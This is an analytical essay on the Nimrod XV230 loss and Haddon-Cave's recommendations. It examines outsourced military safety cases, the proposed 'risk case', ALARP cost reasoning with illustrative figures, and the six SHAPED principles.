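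The list doesn't give figures for how many military safety cases had each fault, and parts of it fit the Nimrod's own case badly. BAE Systems, which worked on the case, had inherited the aircraft's design, so its position was very different from that of a consultancy that had never seen the aircraft. Haddon-Cave told an audience in 2017 that the case was "entirely outsourced", but *The Nimrod Review* more accurately attributes it to BAE Systems and the IPT together.

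### Testing the argument against outsourcing

Haddon-Cave's objection to outsourcing runs through his list without appearing there as a single argument. Set out in steps, it is roughly this:

1. An outside firm does not know how crews fly and maintain the aircraft.
2. Its fees reward it for producing paper.
3. Its customer wants to hear that the aircraft is safe, and the firm wants to please its customer.
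4. If outsiders do the analysis, the organisation that has to act on it learns nothing.
5. An in-house team would do better in these respects.
6. Therefore the armed forces should write their own safety cases.

The claim about operating knowledge is well supported, most clearly by the mistake about the Nimrod's cross-feed duct. But operators do not know everything. Predicting the refuelling overflow required an understanding of pressures across the whole fuel system, and the manufacturer was the most likely place to find someone who had it. A contract can also require the writers to visit the base, work beside maintainers and check each entry with a crew. The claim is a good reason for crews and designers to write the case together, but not for excluding the designers.

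Whether fees reward volume depends on the contract. Suppose a firm spends *n* days on a safety case and each day costs it *c*. If the customer pays a daily rate *r*, the firm's profit is

(*r* − *c*) × *n*

and it gains by writing more. If the customer pays a fixed price *P*, the profit is

*P* − *c* × *n*

and it gains by stopping early. The number of hazards found does not appear in either formula. The number of hazards that BAE Systems left unresolved suggests a firm stopping early, whatever its contract specified. A better version of the premise is that fees do not reward finding hazards unless the customer reads the work and refuses to pay for a bad job. The same could be said of salaries, so moving the authors in-house does not remove the problem. Nor can payment explain all of the length, since Wilson and colleagues had traced much of the growth to more complex systems and stricter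 standards.

Cost is a weak objection to the Nimrod safety case. At £2 million for each death averted, the illustrative value from the cargo-door example, the 14 deaths represent £28 million of harm, excluding the loss of the aircraft. The £400,000 spent on the safety case would have been worthwhile if the work had cut the chance of such an accident by about 1.4 percentage points over the fleet's remaining life, but it did not reduce the risk at all.

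Customers did want the answer "safe", or at least did not want an expensive answer. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* reports that a former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. In-house authors would feel this pressure more directly than a contractor, because they would work for the people under it. The Nimrod case supports this, since BAE Systems at least left the fatal hazard, H73, open in the log, and the MOD's own staff then classified it as "Tolerable".

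A separate critic is a more direct remedy for wishful thinking than changing who writes the safety case. On an engineers' mailing list in 2014, Peter Bishop of Adelard wrote that British nuclear regulators want "independent confidence building measures", separate from the supplier, that could in principle disprove the claim that a system is acceptable. He thought that trying to falsify a claim and failing was a good way to gain confidence in it.

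The premise about learning is the strongest of the four, because it holds even when the contractor is excellent. If engineers at an outside firm work out which failures could destroy the aircraft, they take that understanding with them when they leave, and the operator has only their report. Cullen's view that the operator should demonstrate safety to itself depends on the operator doing the thinking. The Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly advises its inspectors, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), that a safety case should be "clearly owned by those with direct responsibility for safety". It also cites a 2009 International Atomic Energy Agency requirement that the operating organisation carry out and document its own safety assessment and have somebody else verify it.

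The claim that an organisation "learns nothing" from an outsider's report is too strong. It can learn a good deal if its staff supply the facts, argue with the drafts and deal with the open hazards themselves. Writing a safety case in-house does not guarantee learning either. If the IPT's office staff had written the Nimrod case alone, the crews at Kinloss might have known no more about it than they did.

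Haddon-Cave relies mainly on Brown's testimony for the assumption that an in-house team would do better. The MOD was badly placed to provide such a team. The Strategic Defence Review of 1998 had encouraged the transfer of work from uniformed staff to industry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* lists the Ministry's losses in the following years, including the post of Chief Engineer RAF, the Inspectorate of Flight Safety and much of its aircraft engineering skill. In 2002 the Ministry began a programme to cut manpower by between 20 and 40 per cent. Somebody described the size of the Nimrod team leader's job in those years as "awesome". The team could not find time to read its contractor's reports, so it is unlikely to have found time to write them.

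A shortage of engineers can lead to both outsourcing and a bad safety case, so outsourcing can look like the cause. An organisation with too few engineers to do the analysis hires a contractor, and then cannot judge the contractor's work. If it takes the work back without hiring anyone, it loses the contractor's skill and still has nobody to check the result.

A poor customer can also waste a contractor's good work. Contractors depend on the customer to explain how the aircraft is used, read the findings and pay for the further work they recommend. According to News Sniffer, Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals, five at the MOD, three at BAE Systems and two at QinetiQ. It is impossible to tell from the Nimrod case how much harm the customer did by itself, because the contractor's work was poor too.

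There is little evidence to settle whether safety cases should be outsourced. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021) observe that proponents of safety cases have relied on theory and on plausible, common-sense arguments. The argument against outsourcing has the same kind of support. A useful trial would give an in-house team and a contractor the same old aircraft and the same budget, withhold a list of hazards already known to engineers, and count how many each side found. Without such a trial, the evidence for involving crews heavily is considerably better than the evidence for excluding contractors.

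## October 2009: replacing the safety case with a risk case

Haddon-Cave's recommendations of October 2009 kept the safety case method but changed who would write the cases, what they would claim and what they would be called. In 2017 he told nuclear engineers that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security, but that the method was invaluable and "here to stay".

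Recommendation 22.1 was that the MOD keep the concept on condition that it brought the work in-house and slimmed it down. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise case, maintained throughout its service life, with a single risk register behind it. Under Recommendation 22.2 the MOD would call these "risk cases", to focus attention on "managing risk, not assuming safety". Recommendation 22.3 was that the regulator or the armed services write and maintain them, and take back every case that industry was then managing. Recommendation 22.4 gave front-line maintainers and operators a "major role" in the work. Recommendation 22.6 replaced the definition in Defence Standard 00-56. (Recommendation 22.5 wrote the six SHAPED principles into the Ministry's procedures.)

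Haddon-Cave's recommendations for a new military regulator describe more of the scheme. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 review, lists them beside the official replies. The regulator would set the requirements for the risk cases (21.E.1) and own them, while the Integrated Project Teams (IPTs) would keep them current (21.E.2). The register would hold every equipment and operating risk that could cause deaths, graded by common criteria (21.E.3).

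The register would have suited the Nimrod's problem because the fire on XV230 probably needed both an equipment risk, the exposed hot duct, and an operating risk, refuelling in flight. Common criteria would also have required everyone who wrote "improbable" to mean the same thing by it.

The new name, "risk case", is harder to defend. The MOD rejected it for fear of confusion, and little in the Nimrod evidence suggests that it would have helped. The people who handled that safety case were already sure that the aircraft was safe, and a different title would not have changed their minds. The gradings for the fire hazard, H73, already used the language of risk, and this made nobody more alert.

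### What each definition commits its author to

The old 30-word definition of a safety case ends in the claim that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Haddon-Cave defines a risk case in eight words, as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". An author could be right about one of these claims and wrong about the other.

Suppose that an aircraft in a particular use has *n* hazards, and that hazard *i* has a yearly probability *p*ᵢ of causing an accident with harm *H*ᵢ. The expected harm each year is

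*R* = *p*₁*H*₁ + *p*₂*H*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*H*ₙ

Claiming that the aircraft is safe means claiming that *R*, the sum over every hazard, including any that the analysts missed, is low enough to accept. A risk case contains a separate claim that each risk is ALARP, and nobody has to add the risks up.

That omission matters for a complicated aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft has 100 hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a fatal accident in a year, and that no affordable measure would reduce any of them. A risk case could truthfully confirm that each risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Yet the aircraft would have about a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal accident each year, or about 14 per cent over 30 years, and few passengers would call it safe. The MOD's separate test of tolerability guards against this, but Haddon-Cave's definition does not include it.

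One sufficiently likely and serious hazard refutes the claim that an aircraft is safe, even if no analyst could have been expected to think of it. An accident does not by itself refute a risk case, because ALARP permits some risk to remain. A critic has to name a measure that the operator could reasonably have taken and did not. This makes a risk case easier to defend after a crash, which is not much of a reason to prefer it, but it may also make the case easier to challenge beforehand. A flight engineer can dispute that a risk is ALARP by pointing out that a better seal is available at low cost, without having to argue about the safety of the whole aircraft.

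Haddon-Cave's definition also drops the words "argument" and "evidence". A hazard log with "ALARP" typed beside every entry would arguably satisfy it. The log's author would never have to explain how the cargo door's lock and warning light work together, and so might not notice that they shared a circuit. The definition drops application and environment too, although the RAF's use of the Nimrod had changed a good deal since 1969.

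The risk case replaces "compelling" with "reasonable", a lower but more realistic standard, since few arguments about rare accidents are compelling. "Managed to ALARP" could mean that a risk is already as low as reasonably practicable, or that somebody is working towards that. Under the second meaning, an open hazard passes if it has a plan attached, and BAE Systems had attached vague recommendations for further work to many of the Nimrod's open hazards.

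In practice the difference between the definitions can be small. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues explain that best-practice safety arguments already break the overall claim into arguments that the risk from each identified hazard is acceptable. A good safety case therefore contains something very like a risk case. To conclude that the whole system is safe, its author also needs the premise that the team has found all the hazards that matter. A risk case can do without this premise, which was false for the Nimrod because the analysts had missed the overflow during refuelling.

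### Fire suppression in the dry bay

The fire hazard on XV230 shows what the change of wording could have achieved. A safety claim about it might read, "The No. 7 tank dry bay is safe during patrol and surveillance flights, including air-to-air refuelling." An author can support this claim by listing the safeguards supposedly in place, as BAE Systems' analysts did.

A risk case would claim that "the risk of fuel igniting on the cross-feed duct in the dry bay is as low as reasonably practicable." Its author would have to consider whether the MOD could still shut off the duct in flight, close the gap in the insulation, move the fuel couplings, stop refuelling in the air, or fit a fire suppression system. Anyone costing a suppression system would have to check what the bay already had, and would learn that it had none. Haddon-Cave complained that the safety case never addressed this absence,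 which the RAF's Board of Inquiry listed among the contributing factors, according to AVweb's *Coroner*.

The ALARP test then determines whether the MOD must fit the system. The example assumes that one accident causes £28 million of harm, as before, that the disproportion factor is 3, and that a system for the whole fleet costs £5 million and puts out nine fires in ten. These figures are illustrative, as are the table's yearly chances of a fatal fire somewhere in the fleet.

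| Yearly chance of a fatal fire | Years left in service | Expected harm averted | Most the MOD must spend | £5 million system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 6 | £3.02 million | £9.07 million | Compulsory |
| 1 in 50 | 2 | £1.01 million | £3.02 million | Optional |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | £15,120 | £45,360 | Optional |

With six years left, the system becomes compulsory once the yearly chance of a fatal fire exceeds about 1 in 90. An estimate of 1 in 50 is not excessive for an aircraft with a permanently fitted refuelling system and an exposed hot duct, although one accident is very little evidence to base it on.

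A conscientious team could have made the mistakes in both "optional" rows in 2004. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* gives 2006 as the planned retirement date when an RAF team reviewed the fleet in 1998, so an analyst who used the official date would have allowed for two more years of service. But the replacement was late. A contributor to the forum thread *Nimrod Information* describes a BAE Systems report on the fleet, which he presumes the project team bought because the team was worried about keeping the aircraft flying for at least another six years.

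The bottom row applies the test to a chance that is 200 times too low. Army Technology reports that Baber gave evidence that his team should have graded the explosion higher, and that a higher grade would have warranted further action. Haddon-Cave's definition requires every risk to be ALARP, so the team would have had to ask what else it could do even if the grade was low. But the answer would still have depended on the grade. An analyst who believed the bottom row would have rejected the suppression system as more than 100 times too expensive, and the risk case would have confirmed that decision.

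This kind of error is less likely to rule out cheap measures. If covering the gap in the insulation cost £2,000 for each of 15 aircraft and cut the risk by the same nine-tenths, the £30,000 total would be below even the £45,360 limit, and the work would be compulsory. This is an advantage of asking about ALARP for every risk, but it would have helped the Nimrod only if somebody had noticed the gap.

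The MOD may also have had a cheaper way to fight a fire. The same forum contributor quotes a summary, released under freedom of information law, in which BAE Systems recommended that the MOD "consider utilising" the extended-range fuel tanks' detection and suppression system in normal operations. He adds that other people said it would not work, and the quotation does not show that it could have protected this bay. If adapting the system had cost £500,000, it would have been compulsory at a yearly chance of about 1 in 900.

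How much the MOD should spend on suppression also depends on what it does first. Suppose that shutting off the duct in flight cut the yearly chance of a fire from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000. The most the MOD would then have to spend on suppression would fall to about £450,000, so it could leave the bay without any. If its risk case had considered only suppression, the MOD might have bought an expensive extinguisher and kept the hot duct. Whoever writes a risk case has to compare the measures with one another, which is hard to do in a register with one entry per hazard.

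ALARP also lets an operator keep flying a very dangerous aircraft if the remedies are expensive enough. Suppose that suppression cost £15 million and nothing else worked. If the yearly chance of losing a crew were 1 in 50, the MOD's limit would be £9.07 million, so it could refuse to pay and accept an 11 per cent chance of losing a crew over the six years. The MOD could correctly write in a risk case that the risk was ALARP, but a commander choosing whether to fly would also want to know that the bay was not safe.

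### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

Haddon-Cave took much of his reasoning from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York. They told his review that no system is absolutely safe and that armed forces normally release systems with limitations on their use. They said safety case authors should therefore argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out what operators still have to do. McDermid and Kelly also wanted authors to ask what information operators needed to manage the risks, such as proof of training, and wanted better ways to tell senior managers about those risks.

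Their most useful advice for the Nimrod was to show where controls fell short. An author who had to tell senior officers, at the front of the report, which remedies were unfinished would have found it harder to leave the impression that the work was complete.

Haddon-Cave's definition dropped this part of the advice and kept only what it said about controlled risks. Kelly still made the older claim in lecture slides, which gave the principal objective of a safety case as presenting the argument that a system will be "acceptably safe in a given context" (Kelly, 2011). He seems to have thought that careful authors could make both claims.

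Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, raised a more basic objection in 2011. She argued that asking engineers to argue for safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already held. Engineers asked to show that the aircraft is safe will collect evidence that it is, and they may explain away signs that it is not or never look for them. On this view, engineers should set out to find how the system could kill someone.

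Readers learn less from evidence that was chosen because it was likely to be favourable. Suppose that a reader is 90 per cent sure that an aircraft is safe, and that a safe aircraft always passes a certain test. If an unsafe one would pass only one time in ten, a pass should raise the reader's confidence to about 99 per cent. If the author chose the test because it was likely to go well, and an unsafe aircraft would pass 19 times in 20, a pass should leave the reader's confidence barely above 90 per cent. A reader who sees only the pass cannot tell which kind of test it was, so a long document full of passes from weak tests can look very convincing.

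Leveson also used the Nimrod as evidence. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the accident report as citing the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss, and as finding that they had created a culture of paper safety. This omits part of Haddon-Cave's conclusion. He blamed the culture, but he also thought that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, so he was not arguing against safety cases.

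One defence of the method, made in Wilkinson's review of her paper, published by the US Chemical Safety Board, is that the regulator scrutinises the safety case. The duty holder is legally responsible and decides what the case contains and argues, but a good regulator reads this one-sided argument sceptically before anyone relies on it. That is how the system should work, but QinetiQ was meant to provide the same scepticism for the Nimrod, and its involvement did not help.

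Felix Redmill, a safety engineer, wrote in 2014 that in the 1980s a safety case had to answer three questions: what could possibly go wrong, why it won't, and what happens if it does. Only the second presumes a reassuring answer. Answering the first and third requires engineers to look for danger, and the third would have led the Nimrod's analysts to the missing fire suppression. On Redmill's account, people who used safety cases to reassure themselves had forgotten the original purpose, and returning to it would meet much of Leveson's complaint without renaming the safety case.

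Engineers on the same mailing list debated this in a thread prompted by a New York Times article, *The Next Accident Awaits*. One contributor granted that an explicit safety argument might increase confirmation bias and so make good review harder, but said that, if true, this would hold for every meaning people gave to "safety case". A contributor writing from Bielefeld University thought it almost a contradiction to praise aerospace certification while denigrating safety cases. He took a safety case to be any connected set of documents that claimed to show that a whole system was adequately safe. The alternative was a chain of supervisors who each signed off their own subsystem, often with little supporting paperwork, which was the practice before the accidents at the Windscale nuclear site and on Piper Alpha.

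That is a good reason to write the argument down, but it does much less to answer Leveson. She objects to the conclusion the writer starts from, and a writer who starts by assuming the system is dangerous can still produce joined-up documents. Her critics have a stronger argument when they change the procedure. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) includes advice on avoiding bias and on representing dialectic arguments, which record the objections to a claim alongside its support. A writer who followed it could put "the bay is safe" at the top of a diagram but would still have to include "the duct is hot throughout the flight" as a challenge.

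Haddon-Cave's definition only partly answers Leveson's objection. It no longer has the author argue that the aircraft is safe, but it does call for "confirmation" that the risks are ALARP, and an author can be just as eager to find that. The bias would probably move into the figures. An analyst whose managers did not want to buy a suppression system could use the official retirement date, an optimistic probability and a high cost estimate. In the table, changing the years left from six to two reversed the answer. Such choices are harder to spot than an overconfident sentence, but a critic who does spot one has a specific figure to dispute.

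The new definition is weakest on hazards that nobody has identified. It refers to "risks", which might mean all of them, but no one can calculate whether an unknown risk is ALARP, so in practice it covers only those in the register. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, another thread on the mailing list, thought safety cases "an inherently flawed concept" and warned that an issue missing from the case "falls off the edge of the table". He also complained that engineers fit a good-news story to the plentiful data from ordinary operation, while most of the danger comes from rare extreme events, for which they have almost no data. Both complaints apply equally to a risk case.

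The definition of a risk case does not protect against unknown hazards. A regulator could fix this by also requiring a claim that the search for hazards was thorough, with an account of who searched, how, and what new hazards they found. Haddon-Cave's Recommendation 22.4 would have helped, because it would have involved crews and maintainers, who would have added to the list of hazards.

### A regulator that owns the risk case

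Haddon-Cave probably wanted the regulator to hold the risk case because the IPT, which held the Nimrod's safety case, also had to cut costs, so each hazard it took seriously could add to its spending. A regulator has no aircraft to keep flying and no savings target for the fleet, so it can record an expensive problem without having to find the money to fix it. A single permanent owner might also have remembered old warnings about fuel leaks.

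However, his own recommendations then conflict. Recommendation 21.E.5 was that the regulator independently assess how the armed forces managed airworthiness risks, and 21.A.14 was that it send skilled surveyors to audit them, as the Civil Aviation Authority does. If the regulator owned the risk cases, its surveyors would be auditing their employer's documents, and a surveyor who found a fault like the mistaken entry for the Nimrod's duct would have to report it as the regulator's own error.

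Haddon-Cave recognised this problem for accident inquiries. Under Recommendation 21.F.6, if an inquiry had to investigate the regulator's own decisions, its president would report directly to one of the MOD's most senior civil servants. His recommendations on risk cases include no similar arrangement.

A safety-case regime normally separates the jobs of operator and regulator. According to one account quoted in the thread about the New York Times article, a basic tenet of such regimes is that the operator, not the regulator, is responsible for the ongoing management of safety, and an essential feature is that the operator must make its case to a regulator. Under Haddon-Cave's plan, there would be nobody to make the case to. Cullen wanted operators to write their own cases so that they would demonstrate safety to themselves, and that reason would no longer apply either.

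A regulator would also know less about a product than its developers do, a "knowledge imbalance" that Kelly's slides list as a difficulty in judging safety. The regulator's staff, like the outside consultants, might not know how crews used the aircraft. Haddon-Cave would have brought in front-line staff and left the daily upkeep to the project teams. He also recommended protected funding for the regulator and a review of whether the project teams had enough skilled people, so he evidently did not think the existing staff could do all this.

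Recommendation 22.3 names the regulator, alongside the services, among those who should draw up the cases. This makes it difficult to read "own" as meaning only that the regulator would set the format, hold the master copy and approve changes while the services did the analysis, although that reading would remove most of the conflict.

Haddon-Cave also proposed that named officers, the duty holders, answer personally for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Giving the regulator ownership of the risk case would have weakened that accountability. After a crash, a duty holder could have pointed to the regulator's confirmation that the risks were ALARP, and the regulator could have replied that the duty holder had decided to fly. The MOD instead gave duty holders ownership of the in-service safety case and made the regulator its auditor. An officer who has to defend a case to an auditor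 has more reason to read it than one who receives it already approved.

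## October 2009: the six SHAPED principles

An officer can be accountable for a risk case only if he can find, read and understand it, and hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss could have done that with the Nimrod's safety case. In Recommendation 22.5, Haddon-Cave asked the MOD to write the six SHAPED principles into Business Procedure 1201 and other regulations, but he didn't define them in the recommendation. Their meaning comes mostly from the twelve shortcomings he described in the same chapter, because each principle reverses at least one.

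To illustrate the six principles, Haddon-Cave (2013) told the oil and gas industry in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that a safety case should be like the Pompidou Centre in Paris, whose pipes and escalators are on the outside, so that anyone can see how the building works.

### Succinct

A succinct risk case is short enough for one person to read and selective enough to show which hazards could destroy the aircraft. Haddon-Cave was reacting to long military safety cases in which minor and catastrophic hazards were treated alike. A simple test is to give a squadron commander the main report for an afternoon, then ask him to name, without looking at it, the five hazards most likely to kill a crew. If he cannot, the report is too long or in the wrong order.

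Length matters because readers run out of time. Suppose an officer has four hours and reads 20 pages an hour, and a report contains one fatal error, equally likely to be on any page. He will reach the error in an 80-page report but has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching it in an 800-page one. But if the author shortened the report from 800 pages to 80 by leaving out the passage with the error, the officer has no chance of finding it.

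Detail left out of the main text usually goes into the hazard log and the test reports, with pointers to it, as Lord Cullen advised after Ladbroke Grove. Wilson and colleagues noted that a large volume of low-level analysis can obscure the main argument, but that engineers find it difficult to keep links between separate documents consistent, and that without good software this takes rigorous human review. If a report has 100 links and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of going out of date in a year, the chance that all of them are still right at the end of the year is about 13 per cent.

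Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) have seen both faults. Some authors paste so much detail into the main document that readers cannot find the significant claims, and others make the supporting information hard to trace. ONR also describes authors who assume early on, without support, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire, and then treat the assumption as a fact in later sections. Summarising makes this mistake easier to make, because an author trying to be brief is likely to cut the words "we assume".

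An author shortening a risk case should probably cut the favourable material first. A strong control can be summarised in one line, with the detail left to the hazard log, but every weak control and untested assumption behind a fatal hazard should stay in the main text. ONR similarly says that authors should explain potential weaknesses openly, for instance in the summary.

### Home-grown

The "home-grown" principle sums up Recommendations 22.3 and 22.4, which would have ended the routine outsourcing of risk cases. To test whether a risk case meets it, an auditor could pick an entry, walk to the aircraft with the officer responsible, and ask him to explain the entry there without telephoning the contractor. A signature on the cover would not be enough. "Can you show me?" was one of the questions Haddon-Cave wanted people to ask at every stage of safety work.

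Risk cases for old aircraft are the hardest to write in-house. In 2013 Haddon-Cave listed a diminishing pool of skilled engineers and a decline in corporate knowledge among the problems of these aircraft. He also warned that outsourcing can corrode an organisation's own skills and that giving up control may be irreversible. A service that has outsourced its engineering for ten years therefore has the strongest reason to take the work back but the fewest people to do it. For such organisations he set a milder condition than in his recommendations. They should write rigorous contracts, remain an "intelligent customer", and follow his advice not to "outsource your thinking". A project team that met this condition would get most of the benefit of the home-grown principle even if a contractor did much of the analysis.

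The home-grown principle is in tension with independence, one of four principles (with leadership, people and simplicity) that Haddon-Cave placed above everything else in his report. He wanted independence in setting safety policy and in regulation, auditing and enforcement, but he did not ask for independent authors. A squadron can therefore write its own risk case and still satisfy him, provided that somebody else audits it.

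How much the auditor adds depends on whether he overlooks the same things as the author. Suppose that each of them has a chance *q* of missing a particular hazard, and that *r* measures how far their mistakes coincide, from 0 if the mistakes are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss the hazard is

*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 20 per cent, this comes to 4 per cent when *r* is 0, 12 per cent when *r* is 0.5, and 20 per cent when *r* is 1, which makes the audit worthless. For the Nimrod, *r* was close to 1 because BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the MOD's project team all assumed that the aircraft was safe. Home-grown cases could have the same weakness if the auditors come from the small community that flies and repairs the aircraft. Haddon-Cave said he was a great believer in "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", and it would help if that person had never served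 at Kinloss.

Home-grown judgement can also simply be bad. It was the MOD's own team, after all, that called the fire hazard tolerable.

### Accessible

According to the Military Aviation Authority, the Nimrod's safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems' site at Chadderton. Chadderton is near Manchester, almost 300 miles from Kinloss. To find out that the analysts didn't think the cross-feed duct was hot throughout the flight, a flight engineer who knew that it was would have had to learn that the case existed, travel to Chadderton and persuade BAE to let him use the terminal.

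To test access, somebody can time a maintainer on a night shift as he opens the entry for the compartment he is working in, then ask how he would report a mistake in it. The second part matters more, since finding an error does nothing unless the reader can get it corrected. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, part of the MOD's safety guidance, calls for an update whenever a relevant incident happens or new information about a hazard emerges, and says that all appropriate project staff should be able to see the log. Much depends on who counts as appropriate, because the people at Kinloss who mended the leaks had the information, whether or not anyone thought of them as project staff.

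Security classification limits how far the MOD can apply this principle. The risk case for a reconnaissance aircraft lists the most likely ways of losing the aircraft, and may describe how it operates over hostile territory. Haddon-Cave's single risk register makes the problem worse, because a complete list of fatal weaknesses is more useful to an enemy than any one item on it.

The MOD could classify each entry separately and put tactical details in a restricted annex. An entry for the dry bay would have contained little worth hiding, since an enemy gains almost nothing from knowing that a fuel pipe runs beside a hot duct. But if secret missions involved more air-to-air refuelling, maintainers without access to the annex would not see the figures showing that an overflow was more likely. Secrecy also helps anyone who wants to avoid being corrected. A good check on a restricted entry is to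 name the people most likely to spot a mistake in it and ask whether they have clearance to read it.

### Proportionate

This principle applies both to the cost of a safety case and to the attention that each hazard gets in it.

Cost is easier to measure but can mislead. Human Factors 101 puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million, against £400,000 for the first. If the loss of a crew represents £28 million of harm, as in the earlier examples, a £3 million safety case is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a loss by at least about 11 percentage points over the fleet's remaining life. That is a large reduction, but a competent safety case for an aircraft with an exposed hot duct might have achieved it, and would then have been better value than the cheaper one.

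The test for attention is to add up the hours the team spent on each hazard and compare them with the harm each could do. If most of the hours went on hazards that could at worst injure one person, the team has its priorities wrong.

A team has to judge how large a hazard is before deciding how much work it deserves, but often only that work will reveal its size. Suppose that analysts rank hazards by yearly probability multiplied by harm. A slippery step in the cabin breaks someone's wrist one year in ten, at a cost of £30,000, so its expected harm is £3,000 a year. A fire in the dry bay would do £28 million of harm, and if the analysts put its chance at 1 in 10,000 a year, its expected harm is £2,800, slightly less than that of the step. If the chance were really 1 in 50, the fire's expected harm would be £560,000 a year, nearly 190 times that of the step. A team that followed the principle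 using the wrong estimate would spend less time on the dry bay than on the step, and so would be unlikely to discover the error.

One solution is to ignore probability in the first round. Analysts are often wrong about how likely an accident is, but much less often about whether a fire beside a fuel tank could kill everyone aboard. ONR lists unrealistically low frequencies for unlikely events among the common faults of nuclear safety cases. For every hazard that could destroy the aircraft, analysts would visit the aircraft and search the maintenance records before anyone estimated the hazard's probability. The list might be long for a military aircraft, so this would cost more than Haddon-Cave wanted to spend, judging by his complaints about expense.

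### Easy to understand

ONR has also seen the obscure language that Haddon-Cave complained of in the nuclear industry. Writers there treat much of a safety case as a technical dissertation and forget the people who have to use it to operate the plant. ONR distinguishes between a safety case that is technically sound and one that is fit for purpose. It often traces the problem to a lack of users in the writing and reviewing, or to signing the case off without a "usability" test.

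ONR does not set out the test there, but one way to do it would be to give the same entry to a pilot and a maintainer, separately, for ten minutes, then ask each what could go wrong, what prevents it, and what they personally have to do to keep it that way. An entry written only for engineers will fail with the pilot, and one without any technical terms may fail with the maintainer, who needs to know which seal to look at. A duty holder deciding whether to accept the risk mainly needs to know its size and the cost of reducing it. No single text is equally easy for all three, so the author may need a plain summary of the hazard followed by separate lines for the people who must act on it.

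Plain words can also be less clear than numbers. The safety case called a fuel-pipe leak "improbable", which the Military Aviation Authority explains meant one leak from a fuel coupling in a million flying hours. The Authority also reports the Review's figure of 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988. Even "one leak in a million flying hours" can be read in at least three ways. The table below compares these readings with the 1988 figure, assuming that the fleet flies 10,000 hours a year and that each aircraft has 400 couplings, all equally likely to leak, with nine in the starboard dry bay.

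| One leak in a million flying hours from… | Leaks a year this implies | Leaks a year on the 1988 figure | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| each coupling | 4 | 30 | 7.5 |
| the nine couplings in the bay together | 0.01 | 0.7 | about 70 |
| all the couplings on an aircraft together | 0.01 | 30 | 3,000 |

Every reading is too low. Maintainers could have objected at once to "the whole fleet has a leaking coupling about once a century", but "improbable" and even "one in a million flying hours" were hard for them to challenge because nobody at Kinloss thought in millions of flying hours.

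The safety case's claim about fire suppression was easy to understand but false. The Authority points out that a false claim of this kind can discourage people from thinking further about the fire. Clear writing helps a reader who knows the bay to spot an error, but it also makes the error more convincing to a reader who doesn't. Making a safety case easy to understand is therefore only safe if the right people also have access to the document.

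### Document-lite

The "document-lite" principle is easy to confuse with succinctness. A team could write an excellent ten-page report and still keep a huge volume of paper behind it, which Haddon-Cave also objected to. He liked to quote Commodore Andrew McFarlane, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, who told him that "Safety is delivered by people, not paper". The Military Aviation Authority later found that many safety cases had become collections of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim about safety.

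An auditor can take any document in the collection and ask which decision depends on it and who last opened it. If nobody can answer either question, the team should probably stop producing documents of that kind.

But written records matter a great deal after an accident. Haddon-Cave could show that BAE Systems had left the fire hazard "Open" and "Unclassified" largely because the company had recorded this in writing. If the safety case had been a single page of reassurance, he would have found it much harder to establish who had known what. Officials and companies that might face an inquiry have their own reasons to like a rule that favours fewer documents.

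Records are just as useful before an accident. ASEMS treats written records of safety decisions as protection against staff turnover and the loss of corporate memory, a danger in an organisation where officers change posts every few years. Haddon-Cave told the oil industry that collecting and analysing data, trends and patterns well is vital for ageing equipment. The MOD failed to notice that Nimrod fuel leaks were increasing because it did not use its records.

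The principle makes sense if it applies to prose and not to data. Leak reports, inspection results and photographs are easy to keep, and nobody has to read them until they need them. Template text, repeated descriptions of the aircraft and paragraphs written to fill a section can go. The records most worth keeping are probably the reasons for refusing a safety measure. If a team decides against a suppression system because the fleet will retire in two years, a two-line note of the date and the cost lets the next team reopen the decision if the retirement date moves.

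### What the principles leave out

Consider this entry for the dry bay:

> The No. 7 tank dry bay contains fuel pipes and a hot-air duct. The duct is hot only when an engine is starting. The pipe couplings hardly ever leak, and the bay has a fire suppression system. The risk is ALARP.

An officer at Kinloss could write a risk case himself in ten minutes and pin it to the crew-room wall. It would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, easy to understand and document-lite. It would also be proportionate, given that he believes a fire to be extremely unlikely. The risk case would meet all six SHAPED principles even if everything after its first sentence were false.

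The six principles govern the form of a risk case and who writes it. None of them requires the premises to be true, the conclusion to follow, or the search for hazards to be thorough. ONR says a good safety case is complete, intelligible, valid, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward-looking. "Intelligible" covers most of what Haddon-Cave meant by accessible and easy to understand, and ONR asks for proportionate arguments and evidence under "robust". The rest of the list has little counterpart in SHAPED. "Valid" means that the case matches the plant as it now is, which would rule out the claim about suppression. "Evidential" means that somebody can verify the support for each claim, which would rule out the one about leaks. "Complete" covers every activity and mode of operation, including those in which the duct stays hot. "Balanced" requires the author to admit uncertainty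 and weakness.

Listing these qualities is easy, but ONR itself says nuclear safety cases often lack them. The best defence of SHAPED is that it makes a safety case more accurate indirectly, by letting people who know better see the mistakes. The first flight engineer to read the entry on the crew-room wall would probably have corrected the mistake about the duct. It survived in the real safety case because nobody who knew better could easily read it.

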